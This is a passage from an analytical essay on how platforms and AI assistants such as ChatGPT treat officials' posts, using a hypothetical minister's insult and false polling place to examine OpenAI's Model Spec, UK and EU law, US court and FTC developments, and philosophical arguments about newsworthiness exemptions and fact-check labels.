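OpenAI told the model to answer factual questions, such as where people vote, using evidence from reliable sources. Where views differed, the model was supposed to give each one space according to how widely it was accepted and how well the evidence supported it, and to avoid false neutrality when there was no valid opposing view. If the evidence showed that the polling stations hadn't moved, ChatGPT should have said so without presenting the minister's version as the other side of a debate.

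The Spec did not define a reliable source, though. In its 2026 election guidance, OpenAI describes election officials as the authority on voting rules and certified results. This seems a sensible default for the United States, where many separate offices run elections, so a false statement by one politician would usually contradict what the responsible office has published.

In the interior minister's country, where the ministry may be the only official source, the same deference would lead ChatGPT to confirm the false location. To answer carefully, ChatGPT would look for an earlier list of polling stations or a notice from the district, and tell the user if either differed from the minister's announcement. The August 2026 guidance on unsupported premises may also help, because an announcement that a user pastes in is a premise the model can check.

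In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model to give context on moral questions without taking sides, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. An ethnic insult from a minister is serious but not obviously in the same class. ChatGPT could at least call the word dehumanising, as in the propaganda example, but the rules are less clear on whether it should add that the minister was wrong to use it.

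The ministry could also be the developer. Suppose it builds a voter-information chatbot on OpenAI's model and gives the county hall as the location in its instructions. The chatbot would repeat the false location in good faith, and if a voter objected, the ministry's instructions would outrank the voter's. OpenAI allowed developers considerable control over what a chatbot tells users. In one example, a company tells its bot, Fred, not to admit that it runs on GPT-4, and the correct response when a user asks is to deflect.

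OpenAI explained that the model should follow developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", and that its usage policies deal with those who use the model to deceive others. It also promised, in the Spec's overview, not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". But the overview is mainly for human readers, and the model's instructions are in the detailed rules that follow. With the ministry's chatbot, voters would depend largely on OpenAI noticing what the ministry was doing and cutting off its access.

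### Writing a more persuasive version

The fourth user wants a version of the post that will win over pensioners in the western districts. This request conflicts with several rules, and removing its features one at a time makes it easier to see what each rule does.

OpenAI's Root rule on targeted manipulation barred the model from producing content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The rule applied whichever politician or party was involved. For example, the model was to decline to write a letter exploiting a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a series of posts using economic anxieties to stir anti-government feeling among British 18- to 25-year-olds. In both cases it was to offer something for a broader audience instead.

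The rule applied even when people asked the model to persuade them. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old father leaning towards one candidate asks the assistant to change his mind. The model may give him relevant information and the general arguments for the other candidate, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

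If the user stops targeting pensioners, the request becomes political persuasion aimed at everyone, which OpenAI allowed. For example, the model could write a speech arguing that Candidate X was the best choice. But the minister's post still contains an ethnic insult, and the rule on hateful content barred the model from making that insult more effective. The transformation exception wouldn't help, because it covered only material from the user's own text, not new disallowed content added by the model. However, OpenAI permitted paraphrasing, which can make a clumsy original more persuasive, and did not specify where paraphrasing ends and new content begins.

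The Model Spec gave the least direct guidance on the false polling place when the insult is removed. Its manipulation rule concerned people's political views, which a false polling place may not change. Its honesty rule was a default that users could override, and in one example the model supplies invented government statistics for a satirical article. Where local law prohibits misleading voters, the rule against helping with illicit behaviour could apply if the user's purpose was clear. OpenAI's usage policies are more direct and ban election interference and efforts to discourage participation, whoever is responsible.

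The transformation exception also left a gap in the opposite direction, because it covered "restricted" content, including targeted political messages. Read literally, it let a user paste in a finished letter that played on pensioners' fears and have the model translate it or correct its grammar. This would not make the letter more manipulative, but it could help the letter reach more people.

Some of the limits here, too, come from the usage policies, which OpenAI described in October 2025 as prohibiting political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. In 2026 OpenAI expressly allowed campaigns to use its tools for internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation and administrative tasks. It still prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and its October 2026 update specified that this included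 images and video. The company's election guidance gives no numerical threshold for "scaled". The minister's campaign could presumably have an ordinary speech translated for the eastern districts, but not generate thousands of versions for different voters.

These rules became more important in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now handle persuasion through its guidelines on model development and its restrictions on use (Fortune, 2025). The Model Spec's manipulation rule and the ban on scaled messaging are restrictions of this kind. Both depend on recognising a political purpose, which is easy when a user names pensioners in the western districts as the audience and much harder when a campaign makes many ordinary-looking requests.

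### Requests about officials

When a request is about officials, they sometimes get less protection because of their position. OpenAI told the model not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online, but to provide information about public figures that was generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In the Spec's example, ChatGPT should give a user the phone number of the Toronto mayor's office, and refusing would break the rules. It should not give out the mayor's personal number, even if the user insists.

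Unlike Meta's rule on insults, the Spec's did not distinguish between officials and private people. By default, the model was not to abuse anyone gratuitously, but it could if a user explicitly asked and no other rule prohibited it. The model could therefore write a rude poem about the interior minister's incompetence on request, but not one about the minister's religion.

OpenAI's newest election rule for images depends on what a picture shows and does not list the identity of the people in it as a condition. Since October 2026, OpenAI has produced cartoon-style illustrations when users request images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. It aims to leave room for satire and social commentary while making people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence. The newspaper could get a cartoon of the minister carrying away a ballot box, but not a realistic picture.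 OpenAI's bans on election interference still apply to cartoons, which is necessary because a cartoon poster with a false polling place can mislead voters as effectively as a photograph.

OpenAI also marks the images its tools generate with signed metadata about their origin and, since 2026, an invisible watermark called SynthID that can survive screenshots. People can check an image for both with a public tool, which was still in preview in 2026. This could help a newspaper identify a fake picture of the minister if somebody made it with ChatGPT. It would have been little help to the Scottish councillor with a video made using another company's software.

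### When a government sets the limits

An official who can't get favourable treatment under a model's rules might get it by changing the law. OpenAI told its models to operate within local law, consistent with the company's commitments on human rights. If a law required changes to their answers, the models still had to avoid undermining people's ability to form informed opinions. They also had to tell users, in every affected response, what type of information they had left out and why, without revealing the information.

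If the minister's government made it illegal to contradict the ministry about polling stations, ChatGPT might therefore have to withhold the correct location. But it would also have to tell the voter that it was withholding information about polling places because the law required it, which would at least give the voter a reason to check elsewhere.

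## What laws require of platforms and AI developers

British and EU law both regulate how platforms make moderation decisions, and both give the press more help than they give politicians. Neither requires a platform to keep a post up because a minister wrote it. Florida passed a law in 2021 to protect political candidates directly, but a court blocked it before it took effect. For AI assistants, the main legal dispute is whether a developer may steer a model's answers without telling users.

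### Political debate and journalism in British law

The UK's Online Safety Act protects political speech based on its subject. *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 17* (2023) requires the largest social media services to take the importance of free expression into account when they decide how to treat "content of democratic importance" or the person who posted it. A post qualifies if it is, or seems to be, specifically intended to contribute to democratic debate about politics in the UK. These services must treat a wide range of political opinions the same way, explain their policy in their terms of service and apply it consistently.

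A voter who replies to a minister therefore has the same claim to protection as the minister. X's exception for political speakers would probably not satisfy section 17 on its own, because ordinary users' political posts count too. But a platform could weigh the public interest in the interior minister's post, remove it anyway and still comply with the duty. British election law also makes it an offence to intentionally deceive voters about how an election is run, and ministers are not exempt.

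Ofcom, the regulator, suggests in its draft *Indicative Factors Guidance* (2026) that platforms look at a post's subject, its purpose, who posted it and where it appears. The guidance treats an account belonging to an elected official or candidate as one signal, equal to an account belonging to a campaign group or activist. Ofcom warns that platforms could misclassify posts if they rely too much on whose account it is. A politician's post about a family event would probably not qualify, while an ordinary user's post opposing a government policy would. Under this guidance, a classifier would have to assess what each post is about as well as check a list of politicians' accounts.

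The Act has separate protections for journalism. Platforms must offer a fast, dedicated complaints process for journalistic content, which can come from freelancers and citizen journalists as well as newspapers. The draft rules will also give media organisations more of a say when platforms want to moderate their content, according to *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. A recognised news publisher's content includes anything it posts from its own account, as well as other users' links to that material and copies of it, but not screenshots. A reader's screenshot of the newspaper's report on the minister would therefore not have the publisher's protection, although it might still count as content of democratic importance.

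Section 17 has formally been in force since 10 January 2024, but it applies only to Category 1 services, and Ofcom did not publish its *Register of categorised services* until July 2026. Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube are in Category 1. Threads is on a watch list and has no extra duties. If a company appeals against its listing, Ofcom must suspend the additional duties until the appeal ends. The code of practice on how to comply is still a draft. The law firm Bristows (2026) says the consultation ends on 2 October 2026 and expects Ofcom's final decision in mid-2027, so enforcement before then seems unlikely.

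Ofcom's register lists ChatGPT as a search service, for its search function only, and Ofcom has not found that the extra duties on such services cover the rest of the chatbot. Section 17 applies only to Category 1 services, so it doesn't govern how ChatGPT handles a minister's post that a user pastes in.

### Reasons, appeals and advance warning in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives ministers and other users the same rights. A platform that removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account must tell the user which rule it applied and whether it used software to decide. The user then has at least six months to complain, and the platform can't leave the complaint to software alone. After that, the user can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections, which gives them a reason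 to act against a post that gives a false polling place, even if a minister wrote it.

The press has an additional protection under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025. A news outlet can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent of governments and parties, answers to a regulator or a recognised press code, and has people review any AI-generated content. The platform must then give the outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before removing its content for breaking the platform's terms.

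The newspaper could use that day to explain that it posted the screenshot of the minister's post to correct a falsehood. A ministry could not make the declaration. However, a platform may skip the wait if the content is illegal or if it is acting on its duty to reduce serious risks, including risks to elections. That exception could well apply to a false polling place four days before a vote, so the newspaper might get no advance warning when a mistake would do the most damage.

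EU lawmakers are discussing whether to copy parts of Article 18 into the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers broadcasters and video platforms. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a group that studies disinformation, opposes the idea. It fears that outlets will use the protection to publish harmful but legal clickbait, and that platforms have little incentive to check whether a self-declared outlet is genuine. It also argues that supporters have produced no data showing that platforms often remove news wrongly, and that ordinary appeals already work, since platforms reversed fifty million decisions in two years under the Digital Services Act.

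The figure of fifty million is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all kinds of content and does not show how often platforms wrongly remove news. A successful appeal can also come too late, for example when a platform restores a newspaper's correction a week after the election and readers have already moved on. The worry about self-declaration is more convincing. Although the Media Freedom Act lets a platform ask the national regulator about a doubtful outlet, a platform that does not care about the answer will not ask.

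### Florida's ban and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Florida's 2021 law gave special protection to candidates for state and local office and to large news organisations, but not to officials who were not running for office. It barred large platforms from banning a candidate, or suspending one for more than 14 days, during the campaign. The fine was $250,000 a day if the candidate was running for statewide office and $25,000 a day otherwise. Platforms also could not use algorithms to push posts by or about candidates up or down the feed, so X would probably have broken the law by limiting the reach of such posts when it applied its notice.

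Texas passed a broader law that banned platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, whoever the author was. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued both states. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld Texas's.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. It sent the cases back without finally deciding whether either law was constitutional. But the majority said that a platform, like a newspaper editor, is expressing itself when it chooses and ranks the posts in a curated feed such as Facebook's. Under the First Amendment, a state may not override those choices to correct what it sees as political bias. On this reasoning, Florida probably could not make Facebook carry a candidate's posts in its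 main feed.

The Court did not decide how the laws would apply to services such as direct messaging, or to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the platform's own. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any person has made an expressive choice if a platform simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model works out what that means. Courts may soon have to answer that question, because language models now do much of Meta's reviewing. A company with detailed written rules would have a better argument that a person made such a choice than one that left the meaning of "hateful" to the model.

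Since 2024, lower courts have mostly dealt with other laws. The American Civil Liberties Union's submission *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) cites several of their rulings. A federal appeals court ruled that California could not make X report how it defines and handles categories such as hate speech, because this forced the company to take positions on contested subjects. Federal trial courts in California and Hawaii have held that the First Amendment protects AI-generated political speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, they are not covered by the federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts. By that logic, a platform might face more liability for recommending a minister's post than for merely hosting it.

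### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy on AI companies that distort their systems' answers "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). The agency would treat this as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out the theory. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do accurately what users ask. Consumers reasonably believe this, so a developer that secretly steers its system towards another goal misleads them. To win a case, the FTC would have to show that the practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. Trying to comply with a state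 law, such as Colorado's on discrimination by AI systems, would not be a defence. Honest technical errors would not count as deception, but understating how often they happen could.

A company could avoid liability by telling users how it steers the model. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the disclosure would have to be more prominent the further the practice departs from what users expect, and a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks would raise no issue.

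A chatbot secretly trained never to contradict government ministers would fit this theory well. A chatbot that translated the interior minister's "parasites" as "residents" without saying so might also fit, because the user would believe the translation was faithful. An open refusal to make the insult more persuasive hides nothing from the user. Publishing a document like OpenAI's Model Spec may not be adequate disclosure, since few voters who use ChatGPT will read it.

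Civil-liberties groups mostly object that the FTC would have to judge the content of speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that developers have no neutral version of a model to return to, because a model fresh from its first stage of training isn't much use until people decide how it should behave. They compare the policy to a federal agency ordering newspapers to print a disclaimer if it thinks their reporting is ideological. The FTC's examples of distortion, such as correcting "historical injustices" or pursuing "equity", also come from one side of American politics, and a later commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate. The ACLU adds that documents like the Model Spec contain editorial choices like those the Supreme Court protected in *Moody*. It does support regulating AI used in hiring or housing, because it regards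 discrimination there as conduct rather than speech.

In 2004, the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) cite this precedent in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, to argue that the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without judging what is objective. They accept that it could act against hidden advertising in a chatbot's answers, or against health claims that are easy to disprove. Sayyed (2026) agrees with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 but disputes that the whole industry has implicitly promised accuracy.

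The FTC's case seems strongest when a company makes a specific, testable promise. If a developer advertised that its assistant checks claims by politicians of every party in the same way, researchers could send it matching prompts and show whether this was true. An implied promise to be accurate about politics in general is much harder to test.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. If the FTC adopted it, the agency would still have to prove each case under the existing statute, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP (2026) points out.

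### Rules for AI that the US government buys

The federal government has more freedom as a customer. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes certain ideas, including critical race theory and systemic racism, as threats to accuracy, so its version of neutrality is politically contested. Public Knowledge and the other two groups concede that the order may still be lawful, because a government can generally choose what speech to pay for.

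Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's system instructions, specifications and test results. This standard is easier to meet than the FTC's, because procurement officers can be expected to read technical documents and ordinary consumers can't. The order gives officials' statements no special status, so a truth-seeking assistant should correct a false statement about a polling place even if it came from the head of the agency that bought the software.

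### The human rights test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, strongly protects political speech. Under Article 19, a government may restrict expression only through a clear law, for a listed purpose such as protecting public order or other people's rights, and as far as is necessary and proportionate. Article 20 requires governments to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

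Public office can be a reason to protect speech or to restrict it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says that heads of state are legitimate targets of criticism, and has expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. The European Court of Human Rights has held that free expression is especially important for elected representatives because they speak for their voters. Yet in *Féret v. Belgium* (2009) it upheld the conviction of a party leader for anti-immigrant leaflets, reasoning that politicians have a particular duty not to spread intolerance. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN-backed guide from 2012, lists six factors for identifying incitement, including the speaker's standing with the audience. A minister who calls a minority "parasites" is therefore more likely to be inciting hostility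 than an unknown user who posts the same word.

The proportionality test applies differently to the two sentences in the minister's post. A warning screen may be enough for the insult, depending on how likely violence is. The false polling place threatens the right to vote, and removal is easier to justify if a correction will not reach the eastern districts in time. The treaty binds governments, but under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect the same rights. The Oversight Board applies the proportionality test in its rulings on Meta.

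### What companies still have to decide

A platform can still decide whether public office counts in a post's favour, counts against it or makes no difference, and whether an official's post stays up during a review. Secret preferential treatment will be harder to defend in Britain and the EU, where platforms must publish their rules and apply them with some consistency. A secret list of ministers whose posts must meet a higher threshold for deletion would be difficult to reconcile with section 17, although a published policy of extra review might be acceptable.

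AI developers have even more discretion over individual answers. None of these laws directly settles whether an assistant should trust a ministry over a district's earlier list of polling stations, or whether it should add the correct location when the user has asked for a translation without comment.

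## The arguments for and against treating officials differently

The law mostly leaves platforms free to decide whether public office counts in a post's favour, so the choice depends on moral argument. Jeffrey Howard, a political philosopher at University College London, co-wrote two papers on the subject. In *Should Social Media Platforms Permit Violating Content that is "Newsworthy"?*, Gerbrandt and Howard (2025) argue that platforms should not grant newsworthiness allowances, even to political leaders. In *Should Politicians Be Exempt from Fact-Checking?*, Fisher, Kira and colleagues (2024) argue that platforms should extend fact-checking to politicians. The argument for fact-checking politicians is stronger, because the argument against newsworthiness allowances relies on news reporting to tell voters what their leaders say, and some countries have hardly any independent news.

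### What voters need to know

The main argument for an exception has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Voters can judge their leaders only if they know what those leaders think.
2. They need this knowledge most when a leader's views are mistaken or cruel, and those views are especially likely to break a platform's rules.
3. Removing a post hides the leader's views.
4. Platforms should therefore leave officials' posts up even when they break the rules.

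Gerbrandt and Howard agree that people have a fundamental interest in finding out what their leaders think, especially when it is misguided or harmful. They reject the third premise because journalists can report what a post said after a platform removes it.

The argument also fits the interior minister's insult better than the false polling place. Voters who read "parasites" learn what the minister thinks of the minority. The claim that the polling stations have moved gives them only a wrong address, and they learn nothing about the minister from it unless somebody adds that it is false.

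Voters' need to know what an official says is a better reason not to ban the official's account than not to remove a particular post. In *Lies, politicians, and social media*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics recorded after the November 2024 US election, Howard repeated an earlier view that Twitter was wrong to ban Donald Trump. Howard thought that many people who welcomed the ban wanted to stop Trump's supporters from hearing him, and that nobody in a democracy is entitled to make that judgement for other voters. Platforms could still act against particular posts, whereas a permanent ban also blocks everything the official would have said within the rules.

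A related argument is that platforms should preserve officials' posts as a public record. Voters, journalists and courts may later need to establish exactly what an official said, and a post on the official's own account is the best proof. That record matters more now that fakes are convincing. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a brief from a network of governance researchers, describes politicians who claim that true but damaging stories about them are fabricated. The minister could call the newspaper's screenshot a forgery, but could not easily disown a post still on the ministry's page.

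However, an exception only prevents the platform from removing the post. The minister can still delete it the day after the election. A dated public archive of officials' removed posts would be a more reliable record, and it would not put the false polling place in anyone's feed.

Facebook made a different argument in 2019. Adams reports in *Politicians to be Exempt from Fact-Checking on Facebook* that the company said it was not appropriate for it to "referee" political debates. On this reasoning, voters should settle political disputes, and a company interferes when it removes one side's posts, so it should leave politicians' posts alone.

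A company that exempts politicians from fact-checking has to decide who counts as one. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (2026) draws partly on interviews with 20 fact-checkers in the EU, one of whom complained that anyone in their country could escape Meta's fact-checks by running for a county council. After the fact-checkers objected, Meta let them rate people who had never held office, at least until an election was called.

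The company also decides how many people see each post. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) cites an estimate that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of views. If a platform leaves the minister's post up and recommends it to a million people, it is involved in the election.

Leaving the decision to somebody else is also risky. *Awful but Lawful* (2026), from the news and technology research centre CNTI, points out that any policy on harmful content concentrates authority in either platforms or governments. In the minister's case, the government is the source of the falsehood. Howard also suspects that platforms exempt politicians mainly because they fear regulation. If so, the officials with the most power over a company would get the most lenient treatment. Reasonable worries about companies policing speech support narrow rules for everybody more than an exemption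 for people who already hold power.

### Power, equal rules and advance notice

Howard's argument from authority supports treating politicians more strictly. Platforms have a duty to prevent harm, speech can do more harm when the speaker has authority, and politicians have a great deal of it. Platforms should therefore act against politicians' harmful falsehoods at least as readily as against anyone else's. Howard gives the examples that an authoritative figure's hate speech can do more damage and their incitement is more likely to move people to violence.

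An official's authority depends on the subject, though. People have good reason to believe an interior minister about polling places, and much less reason to believe a fisheries minister. Power also makes a post more informative, since voters need to know the prejudices of someone who controls the police more than those of a neighbour. An official's position therefore strengthens both the case for keeping a post and the case for removing it. It favours removal most clearly when readers will act on a false statement before anyone can correct it, such as a wrong polling place posted four days before a vote.

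Another objection is that people who break the same rule should face the same consequences unless they differ in a relevant way, and that holding office is not a relevant difference. FIRE, an American free-speech group, wants platforms to make unbiased decisions and apply their published criteria consistently. Fact-checkers in the EU study made a similar complaint about Meta. One said that users with a small reach get checked while politicians spread disinformation without penalty.

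Consistency alone doesn't rule out an exception for officials. X publishes a rule that favours officials, and if it applied that rule evenly to all of them, FIRE's principle would give little reason to object. The objection must also claim that office is irrelevant, which is hard to defend if voters have a special interest in what officials think. The objection is more persuasive about the incentives that an exception creates. In *Facebook v. Sullivan*, Klonick (2018) compared two of Facebook's decisions. Facebook kept up the posts about a Muslim ban that Trump made as a presidential candidate, although they appeared to break its hate speech rules, but in 2018 it took down the pages of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Klonick wondered whether Jones could have kept his pages by running for office.

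Equal rules can also produce unequal results. If politicians on one side break a justified rule more often, more of them will have posts removed, and their supporters may see bias. Howard argues that a platform should enforce the rule anyway, because going easy on one side to look neutral means treating the other side more harshly. This argument assumes that the rule is fair, which people often dispute.

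Gerbrandt and Howard object to newsworthiness allowances on procedural grounds. Under the principle of legality, part of the rule of law, people should be able to know in advance which rules apply to them. But staff decide on these allowances case by case, after the post has gone up. Gerbrandt and Howard conclude that exempting certain people in this way is in considerable tension with the rule of law.

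Facebook's staff had similar worries. Klonick describes a 2013 dispute over a photograph from the Boston Marathon bombing of a man's leg ripped open to the bone. The rules prohibited such images, and some members of the policy team saw no reason to make an exception, but executives overruled them because the picture was newsworthy. Employees who had spent years writing rules that moderators could apply asked, "newsworthy to whom?", and some feared that American ideas of news would prevail over those of users elsewhere. Publishing a standard hasn't always made it clear. Tech Policy Press' *Twitter's Newsworthiness Standard* quotes Twitter's exception for media that "add value to the public discourse", which could cover almost anything.

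One could reply that legality mainly protects people from punishments they could not foresee, and an allowance spares someone a punishment. But the minority in the eastern districts also relied on the rule against ethnic insults, and an ordinary user who lost an account for writing "parasites" has reason to ask why the minister didn't lose one too.

Douek (2021) gives a different reason to doubt that fixed rules can settle everything. *Governing Online Speech* describes how platforms moved from treating each post as a question of individual rights to weighing speech against other interests, while accepting that enforcement at their scale always involves error. On this view, some balancing is unavoidable. That is a better excuse for mistakes by front-line reviewers, who handle enormous numbers of posts, than for unexplained allowances, which are rare enough that Meta has time to give reasons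 for each one.

The legality objection is also weaker against X, which announces who qualifies for its notice and how likely it is to make an exception to each rule, so that an official can roughly predict the result. Gerbrandt and Howard's procedural argument is against unpredictable favours, so a platform could answer much of it by publishing a narrow exception and sticking to it.

### Better rules instead of allowances

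Gerbrandt and Howard also argue that the allowance is "the wrong prescription for the right problem", because platforms write overly broad rules and then exempt a few of the posts those rules should never have covered. The "Napalm Girl" photograph broke a ban on child nudity because the ban did not account for images of war. They argue that platforms should instead write context clauses that allow people to raise awareness, condemn or satirise.

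A Facebook policy manager told Klonick that the company used to remove images of nudity at public protests, then decided it was important to keep them up, and eventually changed the policy for the whole platform. A platform-wide rule protects unknown protesters as well as those whose cases reach the newspapers. But the example also suggests that temporary exemptions are useful, because nobody can foresee every kind of post, and an exemption can keep a post up while the company rewrites the rule.

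A harder problem is getting reviewers and software to apply the clauses correctly. CNTI warns that consistent, context-sensitive moderation may not be achievable at scale. A clause for condemnation helps the newspaper only if a reviewer reads the correction under its screenshot, and a supporter of the minister could get the same protection by adding an insincere "how shocking". Allowances don't avoid the problem, because somebody has to notice that a post is important before senior staff can consider it. Context clauses at least let the first reviewer make the right decision.

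The minister's own post does not report, condemn or mock anything, so no context clause would cover it. Gerbrandt and Howard therefore ask separately whether political leaders should keep a narrower allowance.

### Can news reports replace the official's post?

They argue that platforms best serve voters' interest in hearing their leaders by letting journalists report politicians' words, and that this interest gives politicians no licence to "abuse platforms to cause harm". This seems right for the minister's post. The newspaper's version includes everything in the original and adds that the stations have not moved. Readers can still judge the minister by the insult, and the report doesn't help the minister send anyone to the county hall.

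The argument assumes that the platform will leave the newspaper's version up. If the same classifier removes both posts, voters lose both the minister's words and the correction. A platform that wants to rely on news reports should therefore make sure it can recognise them before becoming stricter with officials.

Gerbrandt and Howard's argument depends on journalists to tell the public about posts that platforms remove, which is also in tension with Howard's view of fact-checking. When Meta argues that journalists already scrutinise politicians, Howard calls this a dodge, because social media has damaged the press and many people no longer read it. The two positions are compatible up to a point. A few reports can establish that a minister used a slur, and readers can share them, whereas a correction has to reach the particular people who saw the falsehood. But where few people see any news,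 removing the post will leave more of them uninformed than Gerbrandt and Howard's argument suggests.

The Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023) decision tests the argument in a country with almost no free press. In a speech he streamed on Facebook in January 2023, Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat". Meta's specialists found the video broke the rule against threats but kept it up as newsworthy. A UN expert reported that Cambodia had "virtually no free media outlets". The remaining outlets were reluctant to cover Hun Sen's controversial speeches, and the authorities had intimidated them into repeating government propaganda.

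The Board told Meta to remove the video, objecting that Hun Sen's campaign against independent media could itself become a reason to keep it up. In such a country, an official's post may be the only source, which could be an argument for applying the allowance. But the Board asked Meta not to apply it to a government that has made its own posts more newsworthy by restricting the press.

The Board's principle is sensible as a rule about what a ruler deserves. But Cambodians have an interest in knowing what their ruler says, and they didn't close the newspapers. The principle could leave them with less information because their government had already taken most of it away. The better reason for removing this video is that a threat works by reaching the people it is meant to frighten. The speech had about 600,000 views on Hun Sen's page, and the Board cited a Human Rights Watch finding that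 linked it to several attacks on opposition members.

Removal also didn't cut Hun Sen off from the public. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* page, he deactivated his accounts after the ruling and moved to Telegram and TikTok. Cambodians, including the people he threatened, could still find his words there. News from abroad may also partly make up for the removal of a post. *Meta's Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as 'Failure' to Deter Violence*, from the American-funded broadcaster VOA Khmer, described the threats while reporting Meta's later refusal to suspend the account. Meta's internal guidance would also have allowed a Cambodian user to repost the speech in order to condemn it, but people who criticised the government online risked violence and arrest.

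News reports are a poorer substitute when the post is itself an official act. Suppose the interior minister posts, "From tonight, residents of the eastern districts must be indoors by six." The order may be unlawful and discriminatory, but the police will enforce it, so residents need its exact words that night. Removing the post as hateful would spare them an insult but put them at risk of arrest. Hun Sen's threats were somewhat similar. He had said that "when Hun Sen speaks, he acts", and bans and prosecutions often followed his words, so a threat of arrest was also a warning to its targets.

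Gerbrandt and Howard's argument does not rule out a small exception. A platform could keep an official order available, with a notice and without recommending it, if the people the order affects need the original text and can't reliably get it elsewhere. The false polling place would not qualify, because it isn't an order anyone has to obey, and residents are safer without it.

### False statements and fact-check labels

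Most of the arguments so far are about removal. Platforms such as Meta remove some dangerous falsehoods, including false claims about where to vote, but often label less dangerous ones instead. Suppose the minister also posts that crime in the eastern districts has doubled, when it has fallen. Outside the United States, Meta's partners could label this claim if a shopkeeper posted it, but the fact-checking exemption prevents them from labelling the minister's post.

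Fisher and colleagues reject all four of Meta's reasons for the exemption: free expression, respect for the democratic process, existing scrutiny of politicians, and newsworthiness. Howard's replies in the podcast show why arguments against removing a post often don't apply to labelling it.

Removing the crime claim would stop the minister from making it on the platform, so free expression is relevant. But a label leaves the claim up and adds a reply, which Howard describes as the platform's own counter-speech. The right to free expression also can't explain why only the minister is exempt from labels, because shopkeepers have the same right.

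The argument from respect for the democratic process fails in much the same way. According to Poynter (2022), the American journalism institute, Meta argued that limiting political speech would leave people "less informed about what their elected officials are saying". Removing a post might do that, but with a label, people can still read what the minister said and also learn whether it was true. Newsworthiness is a reason to let people see the post, and a label doesn't prevent that.

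Meta's point about existing scrutiny is partly true. In the EU study, more than 70% of the surveyed fact-checkers working within Meta's programme said that their organisations still check politicians outside it often or very often. The survey covered only 23 fact-checkers, so the figure is a rough guide. However, the fact-checkers' verdicts appear on their own websites and not on the politician's post, so a person who sees only the minister's claim about crime will miss them.

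Labels still face two objections. They make the platform something of a referee, even if outside fact-checkers reach the verdict. And the podcast's host, Emily McTernan, suggested that people on the right might distrust fact-checkers whose universities lean left. Howard would limit labels to claims that experts reject with high confidence, and would have platforms disclose more about how they enforce their rules. That limit is a good reason not to label a disputed economic forecast, whether it comes from a minister or a shopkeeper.

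The other objection is that labels may not work, particularly on the politician's supporters. Howard replies that labels can still help undecided readers, and that adding one may fulfil the platform's own duty not to be complicit in spreading the falsehood. Adding a label is enough for a platform that only wants to avoid complicity, but a platform that wants fewer people to believe the falsehood needs evidence that the label changes minds.

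The case for the exemption is stronger when a platform also demotes the post, as Meta does. Brown argues that making speech very hard to find can frustrate a speaker's purposes as much as removing it, and so also needs a justification. Voters who want to know what the minister thinks also lose out if the post rarely reaches them. Howard supports demotion because politicians' falsehoods spread easily, but points out that anyone who prioritizes newsworthiness can ask for a label without demotion. In a later episode of UCL Uncovering Politics, Howard discussed a paper arguing that platforms should often demote harmful posts instead of removing them. For an official's ordinary falsehood, a label alone is the easiest response to defend, and demotion needs some evidence that the claim will do harm.

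### Officials as targets of abuse

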